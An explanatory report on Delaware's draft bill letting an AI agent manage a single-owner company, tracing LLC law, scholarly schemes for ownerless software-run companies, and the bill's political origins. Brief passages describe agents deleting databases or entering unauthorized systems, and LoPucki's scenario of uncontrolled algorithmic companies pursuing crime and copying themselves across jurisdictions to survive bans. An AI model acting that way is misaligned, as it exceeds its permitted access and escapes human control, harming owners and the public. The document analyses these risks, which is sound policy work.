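# Delaware's proposal to let AI agents run companies

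## What Delaware is proposing, and the company law behind it

Delaware is proposing a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have one owner and an AI agent as its manager. An AI agent is software that makes decisions and acts toward set goals without routine human supervision. Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 1 November 2026, described the plan in its headline as letting AI run "an entire business" with "only a single human needed". State officials would first test the plan in a temporary programme, deciding on each applicant separately.

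No such company exists yet. The plan is a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly, the state legislature. Legislators will probably take it up in 2027, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. The draft has already prompted a committee chairman in the US Congress to request documents, according to *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026).

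The TechRadar headline is right that an AI agent would run the business. To set the business up, however, the draft bill requires the future owner to file the founding document and at least one living person to be on record as acting for that owner.

Much of the draft follows existing law on limited liability companies (LLCs) and is hard to understand without knowing that law.

### A company as a legal person

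In an invented example, Dana Reed roasts coffee and sells it to hotels and restaurant chains. If she trades in her own name, she personally owns the roasting machine, holds the lease, owes the bank loan and faces any lawsuit. She can instead put the business into an LLC, Brandywine Coffee LLC. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, she files a certificate of formation with the Secretary of State, who runs the state's company register. The certificate needs little more than the company's name and the name and address of someone in Delaware who will receive its legal papers. Once formed, the LLC is "a separate legal entity" until its certificate is cancelled.

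Lawyers call such an entity a legal person. Brandywine Coffee can own the roaster, sign the lease and borrow from the bank in its own name, and a hotel unhappy with the coffee would sue the company rather than Dana. The company may carry on any lawful business except banking. But a legal person cannot make decisions by itself. Someone has to set its prices and sign its contracts, and the Delaware plan is about who or what may do this.

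Under the draft bill, an AIC would also be a legal person, distinct from its owner and able to sue and be sued in its own name. That status would belong to the company, and the AI agent would act for it, much as a human manager acts for an LLC. Any contracts the agent made would be the company's.

The separation between company and owner matters most when the company can't pay its debts. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC's debts, whether from a contract or from harm done to somebody, are solely the company's, and no owner or manager owes them merely for being an owner or manager. Suppose Brandywine sells a contaminated batch, a hotel wins $300,000 in court, and the company has $40,000 and no insurance. The hotel collects $40,000 and loses the other $260,000. Dana loses the business and whatever she put into it, but the hotel can't take her house or savings.

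Owners want this protection, called limited liability, because they know beforehand the most they can lose, which also lets them invest in a business without watching it every day. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate attorney who was the Delaware plan's principal drafter, gave Spotlight Delaware the same reason for extending it to AICs. He said people form an LLC so that they are "not automatically liable for the debts and obligations of the entity".

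This protection is automatic, but it covers only liability that comes simply from being an owner or manager, so Dana is still liable for wrongs she commits herself. She can also waive it for a particular debt, and a bank lending to a new company may well ask her to. The draft bill protects an AIC's owner in very similar language but attaches financial conditions, whereas an LLC's sole owner doesn't have to contribute any money to the company.

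### Members, managers and registered agents

The owners of an LLC are called its members. An LLC can have one or more members, but an AIC could have only one. Unless the members agree otherwise, they also run the company, and under the Delaware Code those entitled to more than half of the profits control its decisions. They can instead appoint a manager, who need not own any part of the business. For example, Dana could appoint her cousin Luis to sign the contracts and set the prices while she keeps the profits.

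A company could also hold Luis's job. The manager of an LLC has to be a "person", which in the Delaware Code covers living people, partnerships, trusts, corporations and governments. The list does not mention software. A line in the draft bill's definitions extends "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager. The AI agent would then hold Luis's job, with the power to make deals that bind the company. Dana and Luis can already use software for pricing or ordering, but one of them remains the manager.

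According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI Commission that AI agents could be used to raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

One rule that involves a human concerns the registered agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. Every Delaware LLC must keep a registered agent in the state so that anyone suing the company has a place to deliver the papers. Brandywine would need one even if it roasted its coffee in Ohio and never opened a shop in Delaware. The registered agent can be a resident, a firm or the company itself, as long as somebody is there often enough to take delivery; a mail-forwarding address is not enough. The agent accepts lawsuits, official mail and the annual tax bill and passes them on to the company. The company must give the agent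 the name, address and telephone number of a living person authorized to receive messages. If the agent resigns and the company finds no replacement within 30 days of the resignation's filing, the company loses its certificate of formation and ceases to exist legally.

A registered agent would matter more for an AIC because nobody can hand legal papers to software. A hotel suing Brandywine can have the papers handed to Luis if he is in Delaware. Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, papers for an AIC would go to its registered agent or, if that failed, to the Secretary of State. The registered agent would have to forward them to both the AIC and the member representative, the living person designated to act for the owner, and would also hold instructions for notifying the AI agent. The registered agent would need to already serve more than 50 entities other than AICs and to have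 a human officer or manager generally present at its office during business hours.

### What counts as an AI agent

The draft bill defines an AI agent as a software system that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts toward "specific, predetermined goals", and does so "without routine human supervision or intervention".

A basic chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. If Dana asks what to do about a hotel that has not paid, the chatbot drafts a reminder, and she decides whether to send it. An AI agent with the goal of keeping Brandywine's invoices paid would check the bank account every morning, send a reminder if a payment was missing, and hold back the next delivery if the hotel did not reply. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that the agent is the "doer".

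The same underlying model can work as a chatbot or an agent. The roles differ in the model's access to email, bank accounts and ordering systems, and in whether anyone checks each step before it takes effect. These differences also create the added risk. Dana can throw away a chatbot's bad draft, but an agent may email the wrong customer before anyone sees the mistake. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on Chandrasekaran's team, mentioned worse possibilities, such as an agent deleting a whole database or breaking into systems it wasn't authorized to enter.

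The definition is fairly loose. "Routine" allows for occasional human intervention, so software would still qualify if its owner reviewed the accounts every month. "Predetermined" implies that the goals come from outside the software, presumably from the owner. The definition does not mention language models or set a standard of performance, so a fairly simple automated ordering program could arguably meet it. The officials who admit applicants to the test would be left to judge whether a particular agent is fit to run a particular business.

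### What a regulatory sandbox is for

At first, AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited test programme in which the state supervises approved firms and exempts them from specified rules. The term comes from computing, where programmers run untested code in isolation so that it cannot damage the rest of the machine.

Governments use sandboxes when a new product fits badly with older rules. Strict enforcement may drive the product off the market before anyone learns whether it is useful, and repealing the rules exposes the public to an unmeasured risk. A sandbox lets regulators watch a few firms try the product and then write permanent rules based on some evidence. Patibanda-Sanchez made this case for the Delaware programme, contrasting a test with going ahead and "not knowing what's going to happen". If the results are good, she wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox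 and into the state's permanent law. However, anyone who deals with a firm in the sandbox loses the protection of the waived rules.

Delaware's officials have tried to limit that cost from the start. When Governor Matt Meyer signed the resolution that began the work, CoastTV reported that the programme was meant to keep consumer protection and oversight in place while companies tested AI in fields such as healthcare, financial services and corporate governance. In the government's announcement on Delaware News, state senator Stephanie Hansen singled out corporate governance, saying the state would get ahead of others by testing AI agents in that field. The draft bill covers only AI agents working through AICs. Participants would get "limited access to the market in this State" and remain subject to all of Delaware's criminal and consumer-protection laws.

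Firms usually apply to a sandbox because they know which rule is in their way. But Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the draft, and Allan Kyle, one of its members, both told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which regulations applicants would want lifted. Zeberkiewicz thought the incentive was the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. If he is right, firms would apply mainly for the new legal form rather than the waivers.

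### Why it matters that the state is Delaware

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and founders can register a company in a state where they neither live nor work. Many choose Delaware, which has about one million people and was the legal home of 2,287,728 business entities at the end of 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. About 72 per cent of these entities were LLCs like Dana's. The total also includes more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest US companies by revenue. New formations totalled 334,461 in 2025, over 15 per cent more than the year before.

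The Division, which is not a neutral judge, credits the flexibility of Delaware's statutes, the expertise of its lawyers and a filing office that can process almost any document in as little as 30 minutes. It also credits the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where judges decide cases without a jury. That court has produced most of the modern American case law on corporations, so lawyers can often predict how a dispute will end. They would have no comparable case law for a company managed by software, and a Delaware statute would be a likely starting point for it.

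Companies also fund a good part of the state's government. The Division's taxes and fees brought in $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, including $32.5 million from a separate service that records lenders' claims on collateral. In May 2026, Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's financial forecasting panel that the entities on the register would bring in more than $2.1 billion. Spotlight Delaware (2026), which reported the meeting, put the industry's share at about a third of all state revenue. People usually cite this money as the reason Delaware has no sales tax.

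The income has been nearly flat, though, and in fiscal 2025 it was a little below the $2.06 billion of fiscal 2023. Tesla, SpaceX, Dell and Coinbase are among the companies that have moved their legal home elsewhere or asked shareholders to approve a move. A single departure costs the state little directly, because even the largest corporations pay at most $250,000 a year. Delaware's revenue depends on a very large number of companies, so a new form of company is financially attractive. Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting of the AI Commission that one would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

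The draft bill sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC. At that rate, Delaware would need about 20,500 AICs to raise its company revenue by 1 per cent. A committee ruling on applications one at a time is likely to admit far fewer during a test.

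## Before 2025: could software already run a company?

Software could already make a company's decisions before 2025, but Delaware's statutes reserved the posts of director and manager for human beings and legal entities. Lawyers disagreed about whether founders could get around this by writing the software into a company's rules and then leaving.

The stricter statute governs corporations, the form that most large listed firms take. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors runs a corporation. Each director "shall be a natural person", meaning a human being, so neither software nor another company can sit on the board. In a *Hastings Law Journal* note, Daeenabi finds that many of the reasons for this rule are historical and argues that corporations should be allowed to appoint AI directors.

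The same section of the code makes an exception by letting a corporation's founding certificate replace the board with some other arrangement. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), law professor Lynn LoPucki describes testing this exception by forming a Delaware company called BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate abolished the board and put another company, BA 230 LLC, in charge. The Secretary of State's office accepted the filing, and LoPucki concluded that Delaware does not require any human to take part in managing a corporation. A court ruling would be better evidence, because the office can process a filing in half an hour and is probably not deciding new points of law when it does so.

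### What the LLC statute allows

The rules for LLCs leave more to the founders. The Delaware Code defines an LLC's manager as "a person who is named as a manager" in the company's internal agreement or designated under it, and its list of what counts as a person ends with "any other individual or entity".

But software probably does not count as an "entity". LoPucki points out that the law treats an algorithm as property, which cannot own anything or bind anyone to a contract. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, notes a similar limit in the law on acting for others, which requires both the agent and the party it represents to be persons. Dana Reed could not simply name a program as manager of Brandywine Coffee in place of her cousin Luis.

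She has far more freedom over the rest of the internal agreement, which is a private contract about how the company will run. The Delaware Code sets a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" in these agreements. An agreement could therefore require the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The program's decisions would have legal effect through the agreement, even though the program would hold no office.

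### Bayern's four steps

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, built on this freedom in a 2014 article. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, restated the method in four steps, which Dana could follow like this:

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an agreement under which the company acts as a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the computers, and any rights in the software, to the company.
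4. She gives up her membership.

The company would still own its property and could make contracts, but nobody inside it could overrule the program. Bayern calls the result "a very close surrogate for legal personhood". The program would have no rights of its own but would use the company's.

The software could be fairly simple, too. Bayern's first example was a program that runs a network of vending machines and pays people in Bitcoin to install and restock them. The company would need a lawyer if somebody sued, since it could lose by default if it didn't answer, but Dana could put one on retainer before she left.

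The scholar Lauren Scholz has suggested that an agreement to obey software might be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that founders can make the agreement as precise as they like. The fourth step has attracted more criticism, because it leaves a company without an owner.

### Delaware's rule on companies without members

Under the Delaware Code, an LLC with no members dissolves unless a new member joins. The last member's personal representative, such as the executor of a dead owner's estate, can agree to continue the company and either join it or nominate someone else. A new member can also join under a clause that the founders wrote for this situation. Either must happen within 90 days or another period set by the company's agreement, and the new membership is backdated to the moment the last one ended.

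If Dana left Brandywine to its software and nobody replaced her, the company would dissolve. She could allow much longer than 90 days for a replacement, because the statute sets no maximum. Bayern relies on a similar freedom in a model LLC act that several states have copied. But in Delaware a company avoids dissolution only if a new member eventually joins. A 50-year period would arguably leave the company's status in doubt for 50 years, which would worry banks and landlords.

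Dissolution begins a closing-down period, called winding up, in which the company can still sue, sell property and settle its affairs. Bayern observes that this period can last for years and that software could stay in control throughout. But Delaware law leaves little room for carrying on a business that way. The company must provide for its known debts and for claims likely to emerge within ten years, and the Court of Chancery can take over the winding up for good cause if, for example, the last member's personal representative asks.

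Bayern's second version avoids the rule. Dana forms two companies, Brandywine and Christina LLC, and gives both the same agreement, which requires them to obey the software. Each company becomes a member of the other, and Dana leaves both. Since an LLC counts as a "person" and any person can be a member, each company still has the one member that Delaware law requires. LoPucki doubts that an LLC can last without members, but accepts that this pairing would probably work in nearly every state.

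Each company would still need a living person to receive its messages, but a hired lawyer could do that without having any say in the business.

Founders could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines a founder who pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join a company, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them again to vote no on everything. In a post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) questioned whether such a company really differed from one with no members.

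Bayern thought software would have much less independence in a company whose single founder stays on, because the founder can normally rewrite the agreement and take the profits. An AIC would always need its one member, so it looks more like that kind of company than like the ones Bayern designed.

### Would a court put up with it?

Matthew Scherer published a rebuttal, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, in 2018. His main point, as Bayern reports it, was that LLC statutes assume an LLC has members. New York's, for instance, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". On this reading, a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC, and Scherer expected courts to reject any other reading as absurd.

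Bayern answered that a definition cannot override a statute's operative rules. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same act lets an LLC continue for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Lawyers use such provisions to keep companies "on the shelf" until somebody needs them.

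Delaware's definitions carry the same qualification as New York's, so the phrase "having 1 or more members" in its definition of an LLC may not settle the matter. But the dissolution rule is an operative rule, and it supports Scherer's case against the single-company version. It gives much less support against two companies that own each other, and Bayern reads Scherer as accepting that such workarounds could succeed in practice.

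It is also unclear who would bring the case. In one of Bayern's examples, a robot uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and sue. A court that dissolved the company would have to decide who got the house, although nobody had been cheated. In Delaware the neighbours might not be able to seek dissolution, because only a member or manager, or somebody acting for one, can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an LLC on the ground that it can no longer practicably do business under its agreement.

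Bayern is more convincing on the workarounds than on the original four steps, at least for Delaware. But a structure that depends on two shell companies and an absent founder is a poor basis for an ordinary business, because customers and lenders would not know whether a judge would uphold it until somebody sued.

### LoPucki's warning about crime

Bayern saw few drawbacks to these companies and favoured experiments with them. He reasoned that software could already do the same things with the help of one willing human.

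LoPucki replied that the human makes a large difference. Almost anyone who controls a company will stop short of some acts, and the police can arrest those who don't. A program has no body to imprison and no fear of death, and it will lack sympathy unless somebody designs it in. LoPucki therefore expected companies with no human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where these traits would give them the greatest advantage over human competitors.

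The company matters to this argument because it provides a lawful identity. A program working alone could lock people's files and demand a ransom in Bitcoin, but it could not open a bank account, lease a building or sue a supplier. It could invent a human identity, but that would be fraud, and someone might expose it. Banks and landlords deal with companies every day, and in 2018 most US states did not ask who was behind a company.

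Programs are also easy to copy. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 per cent likely to ban such companies, and a program that has set up a copy of itself in each. On average, one copy would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65 per cent.

LoPucki doubted that governments would act against companies without human controllers, because governments compete to sell company registrations. A company remains under the company law of the state where it registered, wherever it trades. A state that bans such companies therefore loses fees and may achieve little, since they can register elsewhere and still trade in that state. One of LoPucki's examples was Delaware, which got 27 per cent of its 2004 budget from company fees and taxes. In June 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State said that a new form of company would benefit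 the state's revenues, which fits LoPucki's account.

The forecast about crime is harder to assess. LoPucki reasoned from what such software would be able to do, when a machine fit to run a complex business might have cost $500,000 to $1 million. The argument also concerns companies that no human can control, so it is weaker where a known owner can intervene, though how much weaker depends on whether the owner is paying attention.

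### The argument for giving AI a legal form

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai later led the partnership developing Delaware's framework, saw an opportunity in the same gap in the law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (*Science*, 2023), they argued that the legal system "may be more ready for AI agents than many believe". They preferred "wrapping" AI in a legal form to banning the development of powerful AI. Wrapping it in a company would give courts a defined target for legal action. They also wanted researchers to build legal rules into AI agents and to train other agents to check compliance.

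In a newspaper version of the argument, Gervais and Nay wrote that LLC laws in several states do not require humans to oversee a company's operations, and that in some states an LLC can exist with no owner, for example after all the partners have died. Delaware's statute covers that example only by giving the dead owner's representative, or somebody the agreement provides for, time to become the new member so that the business can continue.

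Nay has since put the claim more cautiously. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) described the *Science* article as arguing that nothing in several states' law "clearly prevents" an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. That is much weaker than saying the law permits it, and the dispute between Bayern and Scherer supports the weaker claim.

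LoPucki would agree with Gervais and Nay that a company gives an AI an identity, but they disagree about who gains from it. LoPucki focuses mainly on the program, which can now rent offices and move money, while Gervais and Nay focus on an injured person, who now has somebody to sue. Suing helps only if the company has money and stays within the court's reach, and an ordinary LLC guarantees neither. The company's value to the injured person would therefore depend heavily on the financial conditions attached to it.

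### Companies governed through a blockchain

By 2025 Vermont, Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah had passed laws for companies that use software to govern themselves. This software runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single participant can secretly alter it. A blockchain can also hold small programs that follow fixed rules to do things such as count members' votes and release money when a proposal passes.

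Vermont's statute, which Bayern quoted in 2019, created a type of LLC that may arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". He took it as a sign that legislators were encouraging new structures, including some that remove discretion from human managers. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he described the Vermont and Wyoming laws as "almost" safe harbors (rules that protect anyone who follows their terms) for his own techniques.

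Vermont's wording would allow software to take over all of a company's governance, but that does not by itself allow the company to have no members. Members may still own the company, share its profits and vote on the proposals that the software carries out.

An AI agent also differs from a vote-counting program in that it chooses among actions nobody listed beforehand, and its owner may not be able to predict them. A vote-counting program applies rules written in advance, and anyone who can read the code can predict what it will do. Quinn says Delaware's draft is legally new because it expressly permits AI agents to serve as managers, which sets it apart from the blockchain laws.

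### Managing a company and being a legal person

In all of these arrangements, the software acts for a company, and the company is the legal person. Making an AI itself a legal person would go much further. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the dominant theory, in which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, including ships, cities and corporations.

If an AI agent had Luis's job and signed a lease for Brandywine, Brandywine would owe the rent. If the agent were a legal person, it wouldn't need Brandywine or Dana. It could own the coffee roaster and owe the rent itself, and a hotel that received a contaminated batch would sue the agent.

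In a passage that Bayern quotes, the European Parliament once suggested that the most sophisticated robots could have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the more conservative proposal, an "Algorithmic Corporation" that humans would own and AIs would run. The corporation would hold property, make contracts and go to court. The proposal is meant to identify the human responsible for an AI's action and to tell AI agents apart when there are millions of them. Delaware's AIC has the same basic division, with a human or corporate owner and an AI running the business.

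Bayern designed these companies to blur the distinction. Their software has no legal rights, but because nobody else controls the company, the software can use the company's rights as if they were its own.

### States that have barred AI personhood

Idaho passed the first ban on legal personhood for AI in 2022. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman quotes the statute: "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee that the bill limited personhood to human beings, "and that's it". But Liebman points out that both states left corporate personhood intact.

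A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied personhood to AI and even to corporations and government bodies. Legislators removed the prohibitions and passed a general definition of "person" instead.

The Idaho and Utah provisions concern an AI's legal status, and the passages Liebman quotes do not mention who may manage a company. Idaho's ban would stop an AI agent from owning Dana's roaster, but it would not obviously stop an LLC from following the agent's decisions. Bayern notes that states generally leave a company's internal management to the law of the state where it was formed, so the ban would not clearly affect a company from another state either.

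The legal scholar Linda Halsey nevertheless sees a contradiction, according to Liebman, because Idaho denies personhood to AI but grants it to corporations, including any that operate through AI. Halsey has called on the state to repeal the AI part of its ban.

Delaware's draft bill could lead to a similar argument, because it defines "person" to include an AI agent that manages an AIC. This definition would not give the agent any property or debts of its own, but a court in Utah might have to decide whether accepting a contract from such a manager means recognizing an AI as a person.

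## July 2025 to June 2026: from a resolution to a draft bill

Delaware's plan began on 25 June 2025, when five legislators introduced House Joint Resolution 7. It directed the state's Artificial Intelligence Commission, an advisory body, to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. Governor Matt Meyer signed it on 23 July. The resolution's title mentions only a framework for testing new technologies, but by June 2026 the people who took on the work had drafted a bill that would also create a new kind of company.

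The Commission was barely a year old when it got the job. Governor John Carney had signed the law creating it in July 2024. Under the Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission*, it recommends AI policy to the legislature and the state's chief information officer. According to the Delaware AI Commission (2024), one of its first two subcommittees was to work on training state employees and educating the public, and the other on whether Delaware could build its own AI model. Neither dealt with company law. In autumn 2024, Carney appointed Patrick Callahan to the Commission. Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur, would later lead the work on the sandbox.

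### A resolution without opponents

The resolution passed both houses within five days. According to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), the House approved it 40–0 the day after its introduction, and the Senate 21–0 on 30 June. Nine of the ten committee members who released it for those votes did so "on its merits", which in Delaware means they took no position on whether it should pass.

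Legislators had little to object to, because the resolution changed no rules. The government's announcement, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), said that a sandbox "requires actual legislation to become reality". The votes are therefore poor evidence that legislators supported the AIC, which nobody had yet written down.

BillTrack50's *DE HJR7* (2025) lists three Democrats and two Republicans as sponsors, and they also hoped for somewhat different things. Krista Griffith, the Democratic representative who chairs the Commission, spoke of developing AI ethically and transparently. Jeff Spiegelman, the Republican House whip, hoped that success with AI would encourage the state to use sandboxes when it reviewed its rules for other industries.

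According to BillTrack50's AI-written summary, the resolution mainly concerned corporate governance, meaning how companies make decisions and who controls them. The Commission had to give the governor and legislative leaders a written report, with recommendations, by 2 January 2026. In its more ambitious announcement, the government listed biotechnology, healthcare, chemicals and financial services as well as corporate governance, and promised "comprehensive legislation" by January.

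### Approval before there was a text

The Commission met on 25 July 2025, two days after the signing, and approved developing a sandbox. GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reported that Griffith told the members the framework could eventually serve "a variety of sectors". Corporate governance would come first because so many companies are incorporated in Delaware.

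Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez then asked whether the state should allow an AI agent to form an LLC, and what efficiencies might follow if it did. This was close to what the later bill proposed. "We've realized that we have way more questions than any kind of answer," she told the Commission.

The July vote therefore gave permission to start work. It came ten months before the draft bill, so the members could not have been endorsing the AIC. At the same meeting, Callahan promised that regulators "and the public" would be "involved from the start". The draft fits that promise poorly because, as Quinn reported, it would exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act many of the records that firms submit to regulators.

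### Who wrote the draft

The Commission created a third subcommittee for the sandbox, with Callahan as its chair. Patibanda-Sanchez formed a separate group to investigate possible structures for a sandbox. According to the Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), she briefed the subcommittee on her group's work, and the subcommittee planned to refine the ideas into possible legislation "in coming weeks". The Commission sent the report to the governor and legislative leaders on 22 December, eleven days before the resolution's deadline. The report has one paragraph on the sandbox and makes no recommendation about it.

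The draft bill took until 2 June 2026, about five months later than the government had promised. Its principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, practises at the Wilmington law firm Richards, Layton and Finger. The initials DLS at the foot of every page suggest that the text also went through the Division of Legislative Services, which drafts bills for the legislature.

It is not unusual for private lawyers to write Delaware's company law. A group of scholars and attorneys drafted SB 21, an important 2025 change to the rules for corporations, according to Newsio's *Despite Coinbase departure only 28 companies have left Delaware this year* (2025). Such lawyers know the statutes and the courts well. They also advise clients who would use a new company form, so they stand to gain work if it succeeds.

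The draft's sponsor line is blank. Its heading names the 153rd General Assembly, which sat in 2025 and 2026, but if the bill waits until 2027, as expected, a newly elected legislature will decide on it. To pass, the bill would need votes from three-fifths of all members of each house, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

### From five industries to one kind of company

In July 2025 officials described a sandbox for at least five fields. By December the Commission had defined the subcommittee's subject as AI agents and their "application to corporate governance". The June 2026 draft bill from the Delaware House of Representatives would let a firm enter the programme only to test an agent "through an AIC".

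Suppose a Delaware hospital company wants an AI agent to schedule its operating rooms and reorder its drugs, but a state licensing rule prevents it. In a general sandbox, the company would ask for a waiver of that rule and otherwise stay as it is. Texas has a programme of this kind. *Testing the Future of AI*, a guide from the law firm Manatt, says developers there can test AI systems in many sectors, including healthcare, without the usual licences if the Department of Information Resources and any other relevant agency approve. Under Delaware's draft, the hospital company would have to form an AIC, become its owner and put the agent in charge of it, so the programme would not help if the company wanted only the waiver.

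The draft is much less restrictive about what business an AIC may do. "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware, giving examples that ranged from selling coding services to filing lawsuits. When a reporter asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would do so in the real world. The draft excludes banking, but for most other risky businesses the state would depend on the judgment of the officials who admit applicants.

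Neither the annual report nor Spotlight Delaware's account explains why the plan narrowed this way. The most likely reason is that the Secretary of State's office, which registers companies but does not license hospitals or drug makers, did the work, and a corporate attorney wrote most of the text. Corporate governance is also the area where Delaware law already applies to companies across the country.

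The choice made the project larger because legislators could keep the AIC's statute after the test, as Patibanda-Sanchez wants if the test goes well. A waiver would lapse when the test ended, leaving the law as it was.

### Callahan's case: agents are already trading

Callahan's main argument is that AI agents are doing business whether or not Delaware acts. At a meeting in June 2026 he said that the future the committee was planning for "is actually here right now", and that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving agents access to stock trading platforms. In his view, when such an agent causes harm, nobody is clearly accountable and the people on the other side of the deal bear the losses.

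The premise about agents is sound, but Morgan Stanley is a weak example of missing accountability. A bank that lets software trade is still a company with assets, regulators and an address, so customers who lose money know whom to sue. They may struggle to prove who was at fault, but a new kind of company would not solve that.

Accountability is much weaker when somebody runs an agent anonymously, with a cryptocurrency wallet and no company. But a person who wants to stay hidden has little reason to apply to a state committee, disclose any criminal record and submit to a financial audit. The AIC would help most with firms that are willing to identify themselves but whose customers would otherwise have trouble finding out who is responsible for the software.

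Callahan also said he was concerned for "ordinary Delawareans" who deal with agents. The draft does less for them than his remark implies, because its definition of a counterparty covers entities but not individuals.

### Fees and the competition for companies

Another of Patibanda-Sanchez's reasons was the revenue that a new company form could bring the state. Her office would collect it through the register it runs, and under the draft she or someone she chose would also administer the test.

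Officials were also worried about Delaware's standing with company founders. Elon Musk had been urging companies to leave since 2024, when the Court of Chancery struck down his pay package at Tesla. Meta considered leaving in 2025 but stayed after the legislature, with Meyer's encouragement, rushed through SB 21. The departures threatened the state's reputation more than its revenue, because few companies were leaving. Newsio counted 28 in 2025 up to mid-November, when the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced its own departure.

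Delaware changed its rules through SB 21 to keep the companies it had, while the AIC would offer something new to founders who have not yet chosen a state. Patibanda-Sanchez appealed to such founders in the July 2025 announcement, saying, "If you're building something game-changing, Delaware is where you want to be." Molly DiBianca, an attorney on the Commission, called the sandbox a way to use Delaware's small size competitively.

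The new form doesn't fit easily with how Delaware usually promotes itself, though. Defending the state to Newsio, Patibanda-Sanchez praised laws and courts that "respect the good faith judgments of directors and officers". Judges have long experience of deciding whether a human director acted in good faith, but it is not obvious what good faith would mean for an AI agent.

Governor Meyer's interest became public in the spring. On 27 April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that, if he were a governor, he would let anyone form a company that ran on AI agents and stablecoins (digital currencies designed to hold a steady value), and the state would charge a premium. "First to market makes a killing," he wrote, according to JBizNews' *Mark Cuban Says If Was A State Governor, He Would Leverage AI*. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox initiative.

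The project was already ten months old when Cuban proposed his idea, so he cannot have started it. He wanted to let anyone in, whereas the draft that appeared five weeks later has a committee choose who gets in. Meyer's reply suggests that the governor was happy to present the sandbox as a way to compete for business, while Callahan had emphasized his concern about people whom agents might harm.

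The July 2025 announcement mentioned interest from leading West Coast technology firms but named none. A year later, Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether a large company or lobbying group had requested the programme.

### What Norm Ai did, and what it could sell

One company, Norm Ai, did take a public part. Based in New York, it sells subscriptions to AI agents that do legal and compliance work. Its founder and chief executive, John Nay, co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article in favour of giving AI a legal form. *Norm AI*, the company's entry in Stanford University's CodeX TechIndex of legal technology firms, gives its founding year as 2023 and its total funding as $86 million. Investors valued the company at $1.2 billion in June 2026, according to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*.

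The best evidence of Norm Ai's role is a *Fortune* article of 14 July 2026, in which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that a "public-private partnership led by Norm Ai" was developing "the framework for industry engagement with AICs". Because Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State, there is little doubt that the partnership exists. But "industry engagement" suggests work on how companies would take part in the programme, not on writing the bill. The draft was also six weeks old when the article appeared, and Spotlight Delaware's account of 30 June names Zeberkiewicz as principal drafter without mentioning Norm Ai.

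Other descriptions gave the company a larger part:

- Norm Ai reposted the article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) on its own website, where it described a partnership with the state "proposing the AIC".
- PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* presented the whole initiative as a product of the partnership, in collaboration with the Secretary of State's office.
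- The Innovation Attorney, a business lawyer's newsletter, went furthest, with the claims that the statute was "drafted alongside Norm Ai" and that Patibanda-Sanchez had engaged the company to help design the AIC.

The newsletter cites no document for either claim. Both could be true, since Nay had been arguing for this approach for three years and a company can comment on a draft informally. None of these accounts describes a contract, a payment or the terms of the partnership. On this evidence, Norm Ai leads the work with industry, but its influence on the bill's text is unknown.

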